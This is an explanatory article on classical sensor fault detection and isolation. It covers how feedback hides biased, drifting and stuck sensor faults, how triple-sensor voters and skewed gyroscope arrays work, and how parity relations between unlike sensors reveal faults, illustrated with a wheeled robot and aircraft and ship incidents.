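# Classical fault detection and isolation for stuck, biased and drifting sensors, and its use with neural control policies

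## What do stuck, biased and drifting sensors do to a controller?

Fault detection and isolation is a branch of control engineering that deals with detecting a fault in a machine and working out which part is faulty. Since the 1970s, engineers have applied it to sensors as well as to motors, valves and engines, because automatic control depends on measurements, which can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. A dead sensor is usually easy to notice, but a sensor that is stuck at one value, biased by a constant offset or drifting slowly from the true value keeps producing believable readings, and the controller keeps acting on them.

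### The control loop

The *plant* is the physical system under control, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a robot. Its *state* is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determine what the plant will do next. For example, the heading and turn rate of a small wheeled robot on a flat floor are a good enough state for steering. Sensors turn parts of the state into *measurements*. A *controller* uses those measurements and a target to compute a command, which moves the plant and changes the next measurements. This loop is called *feedback*. Machine-learning researchers call the rule that turns measurements into actions a *policy*. It does the same job as a controller and can be a neural network or a formula.

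The robot is the running example. It has a compass, which measures heading, and a gyroscope, which measures turn rate. Each sensor gives 50 readings a second. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) for the compass and 0.02 radians per second for the gyroscope, and it is independent from one reading to the next.

### A model of the fault

Engineers usually write a sensor's output as a sum:

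y = Cx + v + f

Here y is the reading, x is the state, and C is a matrix that picks out the quantity the sensor measures. v is the ordinary noise of a healthy sensor, and f is the fault, which is zero when nothing is wrong. For the robot, compass reading = heading + noise + fault, and gyroscope reading = turn rate + noise + fault. *Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (Yue, Shen and colleagues, 2019) uses the same additive form for the sensors inside the motors that turn spacecraft.

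The three faults differ only in f:

- For a bias, f = b, a constant.
- For a drift at constant rate, f = ρ(t − t₁), where ρ is the rate and t₁ the moment the drift began.
- For a sensor stuck at the value a, f = a − Cx − v, which is whatever it takes to make the reading come out as a.

The last line shows that the fault term of a stuck sensor contains the plant's true motion, whereas a bias or a drift does not depend on what the plant does. If the robot's compass freezes while the robot drives straight ahead, f is almost zero and the reading happens to be correct. When the robot turns, f grows exactly as fast as the robot turns. Adding a fixed offset to recorded data therefore tests a detector against biases but reveals little about how it handles stuck sensors.

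The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as "an unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property or parameter" and a failure as a permanent interruption of a system's ability to function. A biased compass, for example, has a fault but has not failed. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, say the field has no consensus on how to classify or name sensor faults. Other faults they list are scaling faults, which multiply the true value by a wrong factor; noise faults, in which the output is only a random series; loss of signal, in which the output drops to zero; and intermittent versions of all of these, which they consider the hardest to track. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, add spikes,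 saturation at the end of the measuring range and "hard-over" faults that jump beyond it.

Most other sensor problems are easier to deal with than a bias, a drift or a freeze. Normal noise averages out, and the controller's designer has allowed for it. A single spike lasts one sample, and a filter that ignores impossible jumps removes it. *A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy* (Domajnko, 2024) describes short and open circuits as mostly easy to detect, biases as difficult to detect, and drifts as hard to notice in their early stages. Balaban and colleagues call a fault "tame" when the faulty signal stays close to the normal range and keeps some correlation with it, and they suggest that biases and drifts may be tame faults. A range check, the simplest test available, is useless against a tame fault.

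Stuck sensors don't fit neatly into either group. Balaban and colleagues class them with loss of signal as "hard" faults, which makes sense because a frozen reading gives no information about the plant's current state. But a stuck pressure gauge is harder to notice than a dead one, because yesterday's pressure looks plausible and zero volts does not. A sensor frozen by its electronics also loses its noise, so fifty identical compass readings in a row would be very unusual for the robot. Missing noise is not a dependable sign, though, because Balaban and colleagues model a hard fault as a constant plus noise, and a healthy sensor with coarse digital steps can repeat the same reading for minutes.

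These faults have ordinary physical causes and are not obvious when they occur. Balaban and colleagues describe the causes by sensor type. Resistance thermometers that spend long periods at high temperature can drift by several degrees a year. Gaps in the glue between a strain gauge and the metal under it produce a bias or a scaling error. Residual magnetism in the core of a Hall-effect current sensor shifts the sensor's zero point.

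### Why feedback turns a wrong reading into a wrong plant

When a controller uses a biased thermometer to regulate a room, the measurement error causes an error in the room's actual temperature, because the controller drives the reading to the target and has no access to the temperature itself. The bias would not affect the room if a person only read the thermometer.

The algebra is short. Write z for the true value of the measured quantity and z₀ for its target. Let L be the loop gain, the factor by which controller and plant together amplify an error on one trip around the loop. Define S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L), so that S + T = 1. With d for outside disturbances such as wind, the loop settles into

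true error: z₀ − z = S(z₀ − d) + T(v + f)

apparent error: z₀ − y = S(z₀ − d − v − f)

Good control means a large L, which makes S small and suppresses disturbances. But a large L also pushes T, the factor that multiplies the sensor fault, towards 1. The lecture notes for MIT's *Principles of Automatic Control* make the same distinction between the apparent error, which the controller receives, and the actual error. They point out that a designer would like both S and T to be small, but this is impossible because they add up to 1. With a loop gain of 99, the controller cuts a disturbance to one hundredth of its size but passes 99 percent of a sensor bias into the plant. A bias of 0.1 then produces an apparent error of only 0.001 and a real error of 0.099 that can't be detected from that sensor.

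Designers let the loop gain L fall at high frequencies, so T is small there and the plant hardly responds to sensor noise. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, plots these sensitivities for a standard industrial controller and shows that the loop rejects high-frequency sensor noise, while a low-frequency bias feeds back and leaves the output off target. Biases and slow drifts are about as low in frequency as a signal can be, and the loop follows its sensor most closely at low frequencies.

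Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer*, show the effect in a simulation of a device that splits water to make hydrogen. The controller regulates the electric current because hydrogen output is proportional to it. Thirty seconds into one run, they added 2 amperes to the current sensor's reading, nearly ninety times the standard deviation of its noise. An operator watching the measured current would have seen a brief disturbance and then a return to the target, but the true current settled 2 amperes too low. In another run, with a varying supply voltage and a fault of −4 amperes, the measured current again followed its target while the true current ended up 4 amperes too high.

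*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that faults are harder to detect in a closed loop than in an open one, because feedback generally reduces their visible effect.

The textbook real-world case is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which in June 1995 was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (NTSB 1997), about 52 minutes after departure the antenna cable had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning, which computes position from speed and compass course alone. The autopilot did not detect the switch, so nothing corrected for wind, current or sea, and the ship drifted west-southwest by roughly half a nautical mile an hour on average. This was effectively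 a drift fault, because the error in the position readings grew slowly while the autopilot kept those readings on the planned track. According to the master's testimony in the report, the displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its intended track during the last evening. It ran aground about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

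As a check, the autopilot computed its own dead-reckoned position and would have sounded an alarm if the GPS position had differed from it by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was by then dead reckoning too, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

A stuck sensor, by contrast, breaks the feedback loop. Its reading no longer responds to commands, so the controller cannot reduce the apparent error. If the frozen value equals the target, the controller makes no correction when disturbances move the plant. If it differs from the target, the controller keeps pushing the plant in one direction for as long as the fault lasts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, gives the example of a stabiliser that uses inertial sensors to correct its orientation. With faulty feedback, it may overcompensate and shake the object it is meant to steady.

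### The compass and the gyroscope

On the robot, each fault looks different depending on which sensor has it, mainly because heading is the running sum of turn rate. When software adds up the gyroscope's readings to get a heading, an error in those readings becomes a growing error in the heading.

| Fault | Compass (heading) | Gyroscope (turn rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | At 0.1 rad: one jump of ten noise widths, after which the reading follows every turn correctly | At 0.05 rad/s: shows a slow turn while the robot stands still; summed readings are 0.5 rad off after 10 s |
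| Drift | At 0.001 rad/s: moves by 1/500 of a noise width per sample; 0.1 rad off after 100 s | At 0.001 rad/s per second: 0.06 rad/s off after a minute, when summed readings are 1.8 rad off |
| Stuck | One heading throughout every turn; looks right on a straight run | One turn rate throughout; if frozen at zero, looks right on a straight run |

A simple controller for the robot commands an angular acceleration of 4 × (target − compass reading) − 4 × gyroscope reading, in radians and seconds. The compass term turns the robot towards the target and the gyroscope term damps the swing. With healthy sensors, the robot settles on a new heading in two or three seconds without overshooting.

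If the compass acquires a bias of +0.1 radians, its reading jumps and the controller turns the robot the other way. Within about two seconds the reading is back inside one noise width of the target. The fault is visible in the compass signal only during those two seconds, and never if the bias was present when the robot was switched on. In either case the robot drives 0.1 radians off course, which puts it 2 metres to one side after 20 metres. A compass drifting at 0.001 radians per second does not produce a jump. The robot turns to match the drift, at a rate one twentieth of the gyroscope's noise, and the compass reading stays on target throughout.

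If a compass freezes in the middle of a turn, 0.1 radians short of the target, the controller keeps commanding a turn because the reading never changes. The robot settles into a steady spin of 0.1 radians per second, or about one full circle a minute. The gyroscope measures the spin correctly throughout.

A gyroscope bias of 0.05 radians per second makes the robot settle 0.05 radians away from its target, and the healthy compass shows this as a lasting error of five noise widths. An integral term, which keeps adding correction as long as the compass error persists, would remove the error and with it this evidence of the fault. A gyroscope stuck at zero removes the damping, so the robot swings back and forth about its target about every three seconds, and only friction can reduce the swings.

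### Detection, isolation, accommodation

Engineers divide the response to such faults into three tasks. *Detection* is noticing that a fault exists. *Isolation* is identifying the faulty sensor, which can be much harder. If the frozen compass and the gyroscope disagree about whether the robot is turning, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. *Accommodation* is continuing safely without the faulty sensor or with a corrected version of it. Ait Ziane and colleagues corrected for the fault. The input a plant needs in steady state depends on the true current, so they estimated the size of the fault from the relation between the control input and the reading, then subtracted the estimate from the tracking error. In their simulations, the true current then returned to its target. The correction starts only once the system has settled, so the fault still affects the plant during transients.

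Detecting a tame fault requires a second source of information to check the sensor against. *Hardware redundancy* uses several sensors that measure the same quantity, which adds cost, weight and bulk. *Analytical redundancy* uses known relations among different measurements and the control inputs, such as the one between heading and turn rate. The *Royal Majesty* had a second source on board, a Loran-C radio receiver that used land stations, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The autopilot took its position from one receiver at a time and never compared the two. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) called the result a single-point "silent" failure and concluded that comparing the two positions, with an alarm if they disagreed, might have prevented the accident.

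## How do duplicate sensors expose a faulty one?

Comparing the *Royal Majesty*'s two radio positions would have shown that something was wrong, but not which receiver to believe. Any pair of like sensors leaves that question open. If the robot has two compasses, subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true heading:

y₁ − y₂ = (v₁ − v₂) + (f₁ − f₂)

Subtracting one compass reading from the other cancels the true heading and leaves noise plus the difference between the two faults. If compass 1 reads 0.3 radians higher than compass 2, compass 1 may be reading 0.3 too high or compass 2 may be reading 0.3 too low, and the difference doesn't show which.

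A third compass gives three differences. A fault in compass 3 appears in y₁ − y₃ and y₂ − y₃ but leaves y₁ − y₂ near zero, which identifies compass 3 as the faulty one. This works only if at most one compass is faulty. If compasses 1 and 2 both read 0.3 too high, all three differences are the same as if compass 3 alone read 0.3 too low.

### A voter, step by step

The software that makes this comparison is called a *voter*. Oosterom, Babuška and Verbruggen (2002), in *Soft Computing Applications in Aircraft Sensor Management and Flight Control Law Reconfiguration*, describe the usual version for fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers move the control surfaces. For three sensors it repeats these steps many times a second:

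1. Sort the three readings and take the middle one as the reference.
2. If the highest or lowest reading is too far from the middle one, limit it to a fixed distance. Then combine the three into one value for the controller.
3. Compare each sensor with that value. If the difference is within a tolerance, subtract one from the sensor's counter (but never go below zero). If not, add two.
4. When a counter reaches a set limit, declare that sensor failed and ignore it from then on.

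Simpler voters replace step 2 with *mid-value selection*, which passes the middle reading straight to the controller.

The counter prevents noise from causing false alarms. In *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues (2011) calculated that, for two altitude sensors with a tolerance of 9 metres and no counter, about 2.7 percent of fault-free samples exceeded the tolerance. At their 20 samples a second, that is a false alarm roughly every two seconds. With a counter, each reading out of tolerance adds two to the count and each good reading subtracts one, so the count keeps rising only if a sensor is out of tolerance more than a third of the time.

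The readings must also be taken at the same time. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes this as one of several complications in the Space Shuttle's sensor selection, which had to work with anywhere from one to four inputs.

Suppose the robot has three compasses and a voter that uses mid-value selection, a tolerance of 0.05 radians and a counter limit of 50. At 50 readings a second, a lasting disagreement fills the counter in half a second.

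In the first case, the true heading is 1.00 and the three compasses read 1.00, 1.01 and 0.99 until the third jumps to 1.29. The middle reading rises only from 1.00 to 1.01, so the controller is barely affected, and the voter removes the third compass half a second later. A plain average would have moved to 1.10, which is more than 0.05 from every compass, so all three counters would have risen. This is why the aircraft voter limits extreme readings before combining them.

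A drift of 0.001 radians per second takes 50 seconds to reach the tolerance, and the counter needs a few seconds more because noise repeatedly brings the reading back within it. A drift stays hidden for roughly the tolerance divided by the drift rate, so a compass that drifts by 0.1 radians an hour stays within tolerance for half an hour. Mid-value selection limits the harm in the meantime. Once the drifting compass always gives the highest reading, the controller gets the higher of the two healthy readings, which is on average about half a noise width too high. If the voter used a plain average as its reference, the drift would shift the reference too. Detecting the drift of 0.001 radians per second would then take about 75 seconds, by which time the average would be 0.025 radians off.

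A compass that freezes while the robot drives straight still agrees with the other two, so the voter can't detect the fault. If the robot then turns at 0.5 radians per second, the frozen reading differs from the others by more than the tolerance after a tenth of a second, and the voter removes the compass half a second later. But if the robot only weaves a degree or two to either side, the frozen compass can stay in the vote indefinitely.

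How long to wait before flagging a sensor depends on how quickly a wrong reading can do damage. An aircraft can wait only about a second. For process plants, *What Is Real RRF for 3 Sensors w Mid Value Select* (2021) gives the example of an alarm that triggers when a sensor differs from the median by more than 5 percent for more than 5 minutes, with repairs completed within 72 hours.

Removing a sensor can also disturb the plant. In Oosterom and colleagues' simulations of a small commercial aircraft, a drifting pitch-rate sensor pulled the combined signal away from the true pitch rate until the limit in step 2 took effect. When the voter removed the sensor, the combined signal jumped back and the elevator moved with it. Their alternative gives each sensor a weight that shrinks as its reading departs from the others. The faulty sensor's weight had reached zero by the time the voter declared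 the failure, so removing the sensor caused no jump.

Once one of three sensors has been removed, a disagreement between the remaining two doesn't show which is faulty. The conventional system then drops both and flies without the signal or, if the signal is essential, uses their average. On the aircraft that Oosterom and colleagues studied, losing the pitch rate would be catastrophic, so it needs four pitch-rate sensors. The voter can then identify the first two sensors to fail, but not the third.

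### How voters have gone wrong

Small departures from this scheme have caused accidents. In 2008 the flight computers of the Airbus A330 compared measurements from three vanes of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, 25 times a second. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), they rejected any source that stayed beyond a threshold from the median for more than a second. For control, however, they used the average of the left vane and one right vane instead of the median. The two right vanes were close together on the nose, so a sideslip could make both wrong in the same way and the median would follow them rather than the left vane. If either of the averaged vanes strayed from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next average without checking it against the median.

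On 7 October 2008, one unit began sending spikes in its angle-of-attack data. Each lasted less than a second, too short to trigger rejection. Airbus's simulations reproduced the aircraft's first sudden pitch-down with a spike of 50.6 degrees that was present just as the 1.2-second hold ended. Averaging the spike with the correct reading of 2.3 degrees gave about 26 degrees, so the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. Airbus later removed the hold and added a check for oscillating signals, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*.

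In a 2005 Boeing 777 upset, the error was in the last step, permanently removing the faulty sensor. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traced the upset to an accelerometer that had failed in June 2001 with a false high output. The software excluded it, and the aircraft kept flying. When a second accelerometer failed four years later, a software error allowed the first one's output to be used again. The aircraft pitched up, climbed to about 41,000 feet and slowed from 270 to 158 knots before the crew recovered control.

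### The arithmetic of three sensors

Let p be the probability that one sensor fails during a mission, and suppose the three fail independently. The probability that exactly two fail is 3p²(1 − p), and the probability that all three fail is p³. Added together:

P(two or more fail) = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001 this is about 0.000003, over 300 times better than a single sensor.

Sensors do not always fail independently. A *common-mode fault* is one cause that corrupts several sensors in the same way, such as ice, a bad batch of parts or a calibration mistake. If a share β of each sensor's failures has a common cause, those failures make the vote fail with a probability of about βp. With β = 0.01 that is 0.00001, more than three times the probability from independent failures. The three sensors together are then about 77 times less likely to fail than one sensor, rather than 333 times. Adding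 a fourth sensor of the same type cuts the chance that three or more fail independently to about 4p³, or 0.000000004, but does not reduce the 0.00001 from common causes.

Common-mode faults are also harder to notice, because sensors that fail together can give matching wrong readings, and the vote then rejects the healthy sensor. Independent failures usually happen one at a time, so after the second failure the remaining healthy sensor still disagrees with the faulty one.

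A Lufthansa Airbus A321 had a double sensor failure near Bilbao in November 2014. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from the European aviation regulator on replacing the sensors, describes how two angle-of-attack probes became blocked during the climb and the aircraft's stall protection activated. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* adds that the system had switched off the third sensor because its reading differed from the other two. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. Airbus had considered this kind of double failure when it designed the A330 and, according to the ATSB, judged it "extremely improbable".

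An A320 crashed near Perpignan in 2008 after a similar fault. The French investigation bureau, BEA, found that two of its three vanes stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. According to Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft without shielding the vanes properly, and water got into at least two of them and froze. The crew did not know about the blockage and lost control during a low-speed test. Weather can also affect several sensors at once without any human error. ATSB found that ice had affected the airspeed sensing systems together on a Boeing 787 that diverted to Darwin. The two Mach meters on NASA's F-8 research aircraft also shared an error.

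### Five gyroscopes instead of nine

A typical gyroscope measures rotation about one axis, so a vehicle that can turn in any direction needs at least three. Putting three on each axis takes nine. *Optimum Redundant Configurations of Inertial Sensors* (Ephgrave, 1966) showed that five are enough if no three of their axes lie in one plane. Any three such gyroscopes determine the full rotation, so each additional one provides a check on the rest.

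With four gyroscopes, Ephgrave pointed the axes at right angles to the faces of a regular tetrahedron. Four arrows in those directions add up to zero, so the four readings also add up to zero, whatever the rotation:

m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ = 0, apart from noise and faults

A bias of 0.05 radians per second in any one gyroscope makes the sum 0.05, so the sum reveals the fault but not which gyroscope has it. *Failure detection and isolation investigation* studied how to *isolate* the fault in such an array of laser gyroscopes on short-haul aircraft.

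Five gyroscope readings and three unknown rotation rates leave two independent checks, and a fault in each gyroscope changes those checks in different proportions. Ephgrave spaced five gyroscope axes evenly around a cone and combined the readings into five check values in which the rotation cancels out. A fault of size f in one gyroscope adds 0.40f to its own check value, −0.32f to those of its two neighbours and 0.12f to the other two. The check value largest in magnitude identifies the faulty gyroscope, but when the fault is small, noise can make a neighbour's value larger. After the voter removes one gyroscope, the remaining four can detect another fault but can't isolate it.

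Ephgrave also calculated how long each arrangement could run, assuming that a single gyroscope lasts 750 days on average and that nothing outside the array helps find a fault.

| Arrangement | Gyroscopes | Days until reliability falls to 99% | Days until it falls to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at right angles | 3 | 2.5 | 13 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 1.9 | 9.6 |
| Five skewed | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| Six skewed | 6 | 66 | 124 |
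| Three on each of three axes | 9 | 26 | 60 |

Five skewed gyroscopes do about as well as nine conventional ones. Four do worse than three by this measure, because all four have to work for the check to be meaningful, but the fourth makes it possible to detect a fault.

Pooling sensors also keeps the working ones in use when another fails. According to the patent *Integrated fault-tolerant air data inertial reference system*, when aircraft carry separate inertial units, one failed gyroscope or accelerometer takes its whole unit out of service, including five good sensors.

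### Different sensors, and the price of redundancy

Skewing the axes does not protect against failures with a common cause if all the gyroscopes are of the same type. The usual defence is *dissimilar redundancy*, which measures the same quantity with devices that work differently or have different designs. The 777's main inertial unit has six laser gyroscopes and six accelerometers, and its backup has four fibre-optic gyroscopes and four accelerometers. The ATSB found that the flight computer's comparison of the two units reduced the first pitching movement in the 2005 upset.

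Using different sensors protects against a shared failure only if they differ in whatever causes it. Two vanes from different manufacturers can both freeze if water gets into them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*, Boeing's newer angle-of-attack system for the 737 MAX therefore also checks whether each vane moves as it should when the nose rises at take-off. This can catch a stuck vane even when the other is stuck at the same angle. A calculated value can also serve as the third vote alongside two sensors.

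Duplicate sensors are expensive. With three sensors, a first failure occurs about three times as often as with one, so there is more to repair. Redundancy does let an airline postpone the repair, as shown by the 777 that flew for four years with a failed accelerometer. AGARD's *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), a NATO lecture series, also listed the extra weight and the wiring, which picks up interference, but named cost as the main reason to look for alternatives. Wheeler and colleagues add size and power consumption, and consider duplicate hardware impractical for unmanned aircraft.

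Airliners carry duplicate sensors despite the drawbacks because commercial flight control electronics must cause no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If losing a signal is catastrophic and each sensor fails with probability 0.001 per hour, the common-cause share β would have to be below one in a million. The A330 carries three air data and inertial units, three angle-of-attack vanes, three airspeed probes and six static pressure ports, plus a standby instrument with its own inertial sensors. Some drone autopilots, such as the Pixhawk 6X, have three inertial sensors on one small board, where they are exposed to the same vibration and nearly the same temperature. Many small robots have only one sensor of each kind, so they cannot use voting.

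## How can unlike sensors check one another?

A robot with only one compass and one gyroscope can still check them against each other, because they measure related quantities. If the compass heading rises by 0.5 radians in one second, the gyroscope readings for that second should average 0.5 radians per second. This relation is an example of analytical redundancy.

### The compass against the gyroscope

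Write c(k) for the compass reading at sample k, g(k) for the gyroscope reading at the same moment, and Δt for the 0.02 seconds between samples. Over a window of N samples, the check is

r = c(k) − c(k − N) − Δt × [g(k − N) + … + g(k − 1)]

Here r is the change in compass heading minus the change in heading found by integrating the gyroscope readings. When both sensors are healthy, the true motion cancels and r contains only noise. Engineers call such a quantity a *residual* because it stays near zero when all sensors are healthy and moves away from zero when one has a fault.

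The noise determines how small a fault the check can reveal. If every reading's noise is independent of every other's, the variances add up. For a one-second window, N is 50 and

variance of r = 2 × 0.01² + 50 × (0.02 × 0.02)² = 0.000208

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.0144 radians. A gyroscope bias of 0.1 radians per second adds up to 0.1 radians over the window and shifts r by about 7 standard deviations. A bias of 0.01 shifts it by only 0.7, too little to notice. A ten-second window raises that 0.7 to about 6.

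| Window | Standard deviation of r (rad) | Gyroscope bias of 0.1 rad/s | Gyroscope bias of 0.01 rad/s | Gyroscope bias of 0.001 rad/s | Compass jump of 0.1 rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.0141 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 7.1, for one sample |
| 1 s | 0.0144 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 6.9, for 1 s |
| 10 s | 0.0167 | 60 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 6.0, for 10 s |
| 100 s | 0.0316 | 316 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2, for 100 s |

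*The last four columns give the shift in r, in standard deviations, once the fault has its full effect.*

Longer windows make a gyroscope bias easier to detect because its effect on r grows in proportion to the window's length, while the noise grows much more slowly. Compass noise enters only at the window's two ends, and gyroscope noise partly averages out under the independence assumption. If the gyroscope noise instead stayed at one value throughout a ten-second window, the standard deviation of r would be 0.2 radians, and the bias of 0.01 would shift r by 0.5 standard deviations instead of 6.

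A 0.1 radian jump in the compass reading affects r only while the jump lies inside the window. After that, both compass readings contain the same offset, which cancels. Farges's Bordeaux course slides, *Fault Detection and Isolation*, define a fault as *weakly detectable* if the residual responds only for a while and *strongly detectable* if the response lasts. For this residual, a compass bias is weakly detectable and a gyroscope bias is strongly detectable. If the compass was already 0.1 radians off when the robot was switched on, the error does not affect r.

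This check can detect a fault even when feedback hides it from the operator. When the robot turns to follow a compass drifting at 0.001 radians per second, the gyroscope measures the turn, so r moves away from zero by 0.001 radians for every second in the window. When a frozen compass makes the robot spin at 0.1 radians per second, only the gyroscope measures the spin, and r is −0.1 radians over a one-second window. A gyroscope bias of 0.1 radians per second on a stationary robot gives the same value, so this residual alone can't show which sensor is faulty.

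### Deriving a parity relation

For a robot with two sensors, the relation is easy to guess. For an aircraft with dozens, engineers derive the relations from a model of the plant that gives the next state from the current state x and the command u:

x(k + 1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + noise + fault

Leaving out noise and faults for a moment, and writing x for the state at the start of the window, the first three sets of readings are

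y(0) = Cx

y(1) = CAx + CBu(0)

y(2) = CA²x + CABu(0) + CBu(1)

Each depends on the same unknown x and on commands that the computer itself issued. Stacking all the readings in the window into one column Y, and all the commands into one column u, gives

Y = Ox + Hu + faults + noise

The matrix O consists of C, CA, CA² and so on, one below the other, and H holds the terms that multiply the commands. The next step is to find a row of numbers w for which wO = 0. Subtracting the known effect of the commands and multiplying by w gives

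r = w(Y − Hu) = w(faults + noise)

The unknown state cancels out, so it does not need to be estimated. Such an equation is called a *parity relation*, and the rows w that satisfy wO = 0 make up the *parity space*. According to Farges, the name comes from the parity bits that computers add to data to detect transmission errors.

Such a w exists whenever the window contains more readings than there are independent unknowns in the state. The robot has two unknowns, heading and turn rate, so one pair of readings is not enough. Two pairs give four readings and therefore two independent relations. If u is the commanded angular acceleration and Y lists c(0), g(0), c(1) and g(1) in that order, they are

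w = (−1, −Δt, 1, 0), which gives r = c(1) − c(0) − Δt × g(0)

w = (0, −1, 0, 1), which gives r = g(1) − g(0) − Δt × u(0)

Summing the compass–gyroscope relation over 50 consecutive time steps cancels every compass reading except the first and last, and gives the one-second residual above. The other relation compares the gyroscope with the command.

Chow (1980) worked out this general form in an MIT doctoral thesis, *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*. Potter and Suman had already defined a parity space for sensors read at the same instant, which Chow called *direct redundancy*. Ephgrave's four gyroscopes, whose readings add up to zero, are an example with w = (1, 1, 1, 1). Chow extended the idea to *temporal redundancy*, which relates readings and commands from different times, and showed that even a single sensor has a parity relation if the window is long enough, because the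 model and the commands constrain how its readings can change.

A parity relation can also be rearranged to predict one reading from others. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) calls the result a "synthetic measurement". For the robot, an old compass reading plus the summed gyroscope readings gives a synthetic current compass reading. If the robot had two compasses that began to disagree, it could compare each with the gyroscope and drop the one that failed the comparison, provided the gyroscope was healthy. Deckert used relations among unlike sensors this way on NASA's F-8 research aircraft to identify which of two like sensors had failed.

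### Relations that hold for any vehicle

The robot's compass–gyroscope relation is more trustworthy than the relation between gyroscope and command. The compass–gyroscope relation is *kinematic*. It holds because turn rate is the rate of change of heading, which is true whether the robot is empty or loaded, and even if someone pushes it. The relation between gyroscope and command is *dynamic*, because it also assumes that the motors produce the commanded acceleration, and whether they do depends on mass and friction.

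Suppose the robot picks up a load that raises its resistance to turning by a quarter, and the software doesn't allow for this. The robot reaches only 80 percent of the commanded acceleration. After half a second at a command of 1 radian per second squared, the model predicts a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second and the gyroscope measures 0.4. The summed residual is −0.1, or 3.5 standard deviations, although neither sensor is faulty, and the compass–gyroscope residual does not change.

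Chow makes the same distinction for aircraft. Acceleration depends on speed through the aerodynamic forces, which engineers know only from experiments and often inaccurately. Acceleration is also the rate of change of speed, which is exact. A speed sensor and an accelerometer therefore give a check that needs no aerodynamics:

r(k) = v(k) − v(k − 1) − T × a(k − 1)

Here v is measured speed, a is measured acceleration and T is the time between samples. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983) point out in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* that this relation still holds when the two sensors are part of a much more complicated machine. Drag does not appear in it because the accelerometer already measures the deceleration that drag causes. The relation only requires samples to be close enough together that acceleration is roughly constant between them.

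Kinematic relations still depend on the sensors behaving as assumed. A gyroscope that reads 1 percent too high adds an error of 0.063 radians over one full turn, nearly 4 standard deviations for a ten-second window. If compass readings arrive 0.05 seconds late, a turn at 0.5 radians per second that starts inside the window shifts r by 0.025 radians. On a slope, the gyroscope's axis is not vertical, so its readings do not add up to the change in heading.

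Despite their weaknesses, dynamic relations are useful because they can reveal a failed motor. A purely kinematic relation cancels out the robot's motion, whatever caused it, so it can't detect this failure. Dynamic relations may also be the only check available when no second sensor measures a related quantity.

### Choosing relations when the model is uncertain

In a complicated plant, most relations mix well-known physics with uncertain parameters, and the designer has to choose which relations to use. Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divide fault detection into two stages, generating residuals and making decisions based on them. They argue that protection against model errors belongs in the first stage because those errors corrupt the residuals directly.

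Their method chooses the w whose residual is smallest in the worst case. For each candidate w, it finds the plausible parameter values that make the average of r² largest when there is no fault, then picks the w with the lowest maximum. The length of w is held fixed because the method would otherwise choose w = 0. Chow then recommends using the relations in which a fault's effect is largest relative to this worst-case error. The best w depends on the operating condition, so an aircraft would need to store different coefficients for each one. The calculation is also hard, and a designer has to repeat it for each relation.

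Lou and colleagues replaced the worst case with a sum over a finite list of plausible models. Each model has its own matrix, O₁ to O_Q, and in general no w cancels the state in all of them. They therefore choose the w of length 1 that minimises

|wO₁|² + |wO₂|² + … + |wO_Q|²

The solution takes one singular value decomposition of all the matrices placed side by side. This produces a full list of relations ranked from most to least robust, with a score for each. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985), in a revision of the paper under the same title, added a way to include known commands. On the robot with an uncertain load and noiseless sensors, the compass–gyroscope relation would score zero, the best possible score, because the load does not appear in it.

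The variables need sensible scaling before this works. Lou and colleagues give the example of two sensors that measure almost the same thing, except that one also picks up a second variable a million times smaller. Subtracting one reading from the other is a good check, but the unscaled method treats the tiny variable as if it were as large as the main one. To fix this, they divide each variable by its typical size.

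Lou and colleagues tried the method on a model of three linked power generators, with uncertain damping and stiffness, two alternative sets of sensors and windows of five or seven samples. One sensor set with the longer window gave the most robust checks. In all four cases, the scores worsened sharply after a certain number of relations, so a designer can see how many independent checks the plant can reliably support. The most robust relation may barely respond to the fault of interest, so they also describe a version that looks for relations with small residuals in healthy operation and large ones under a specified fault.

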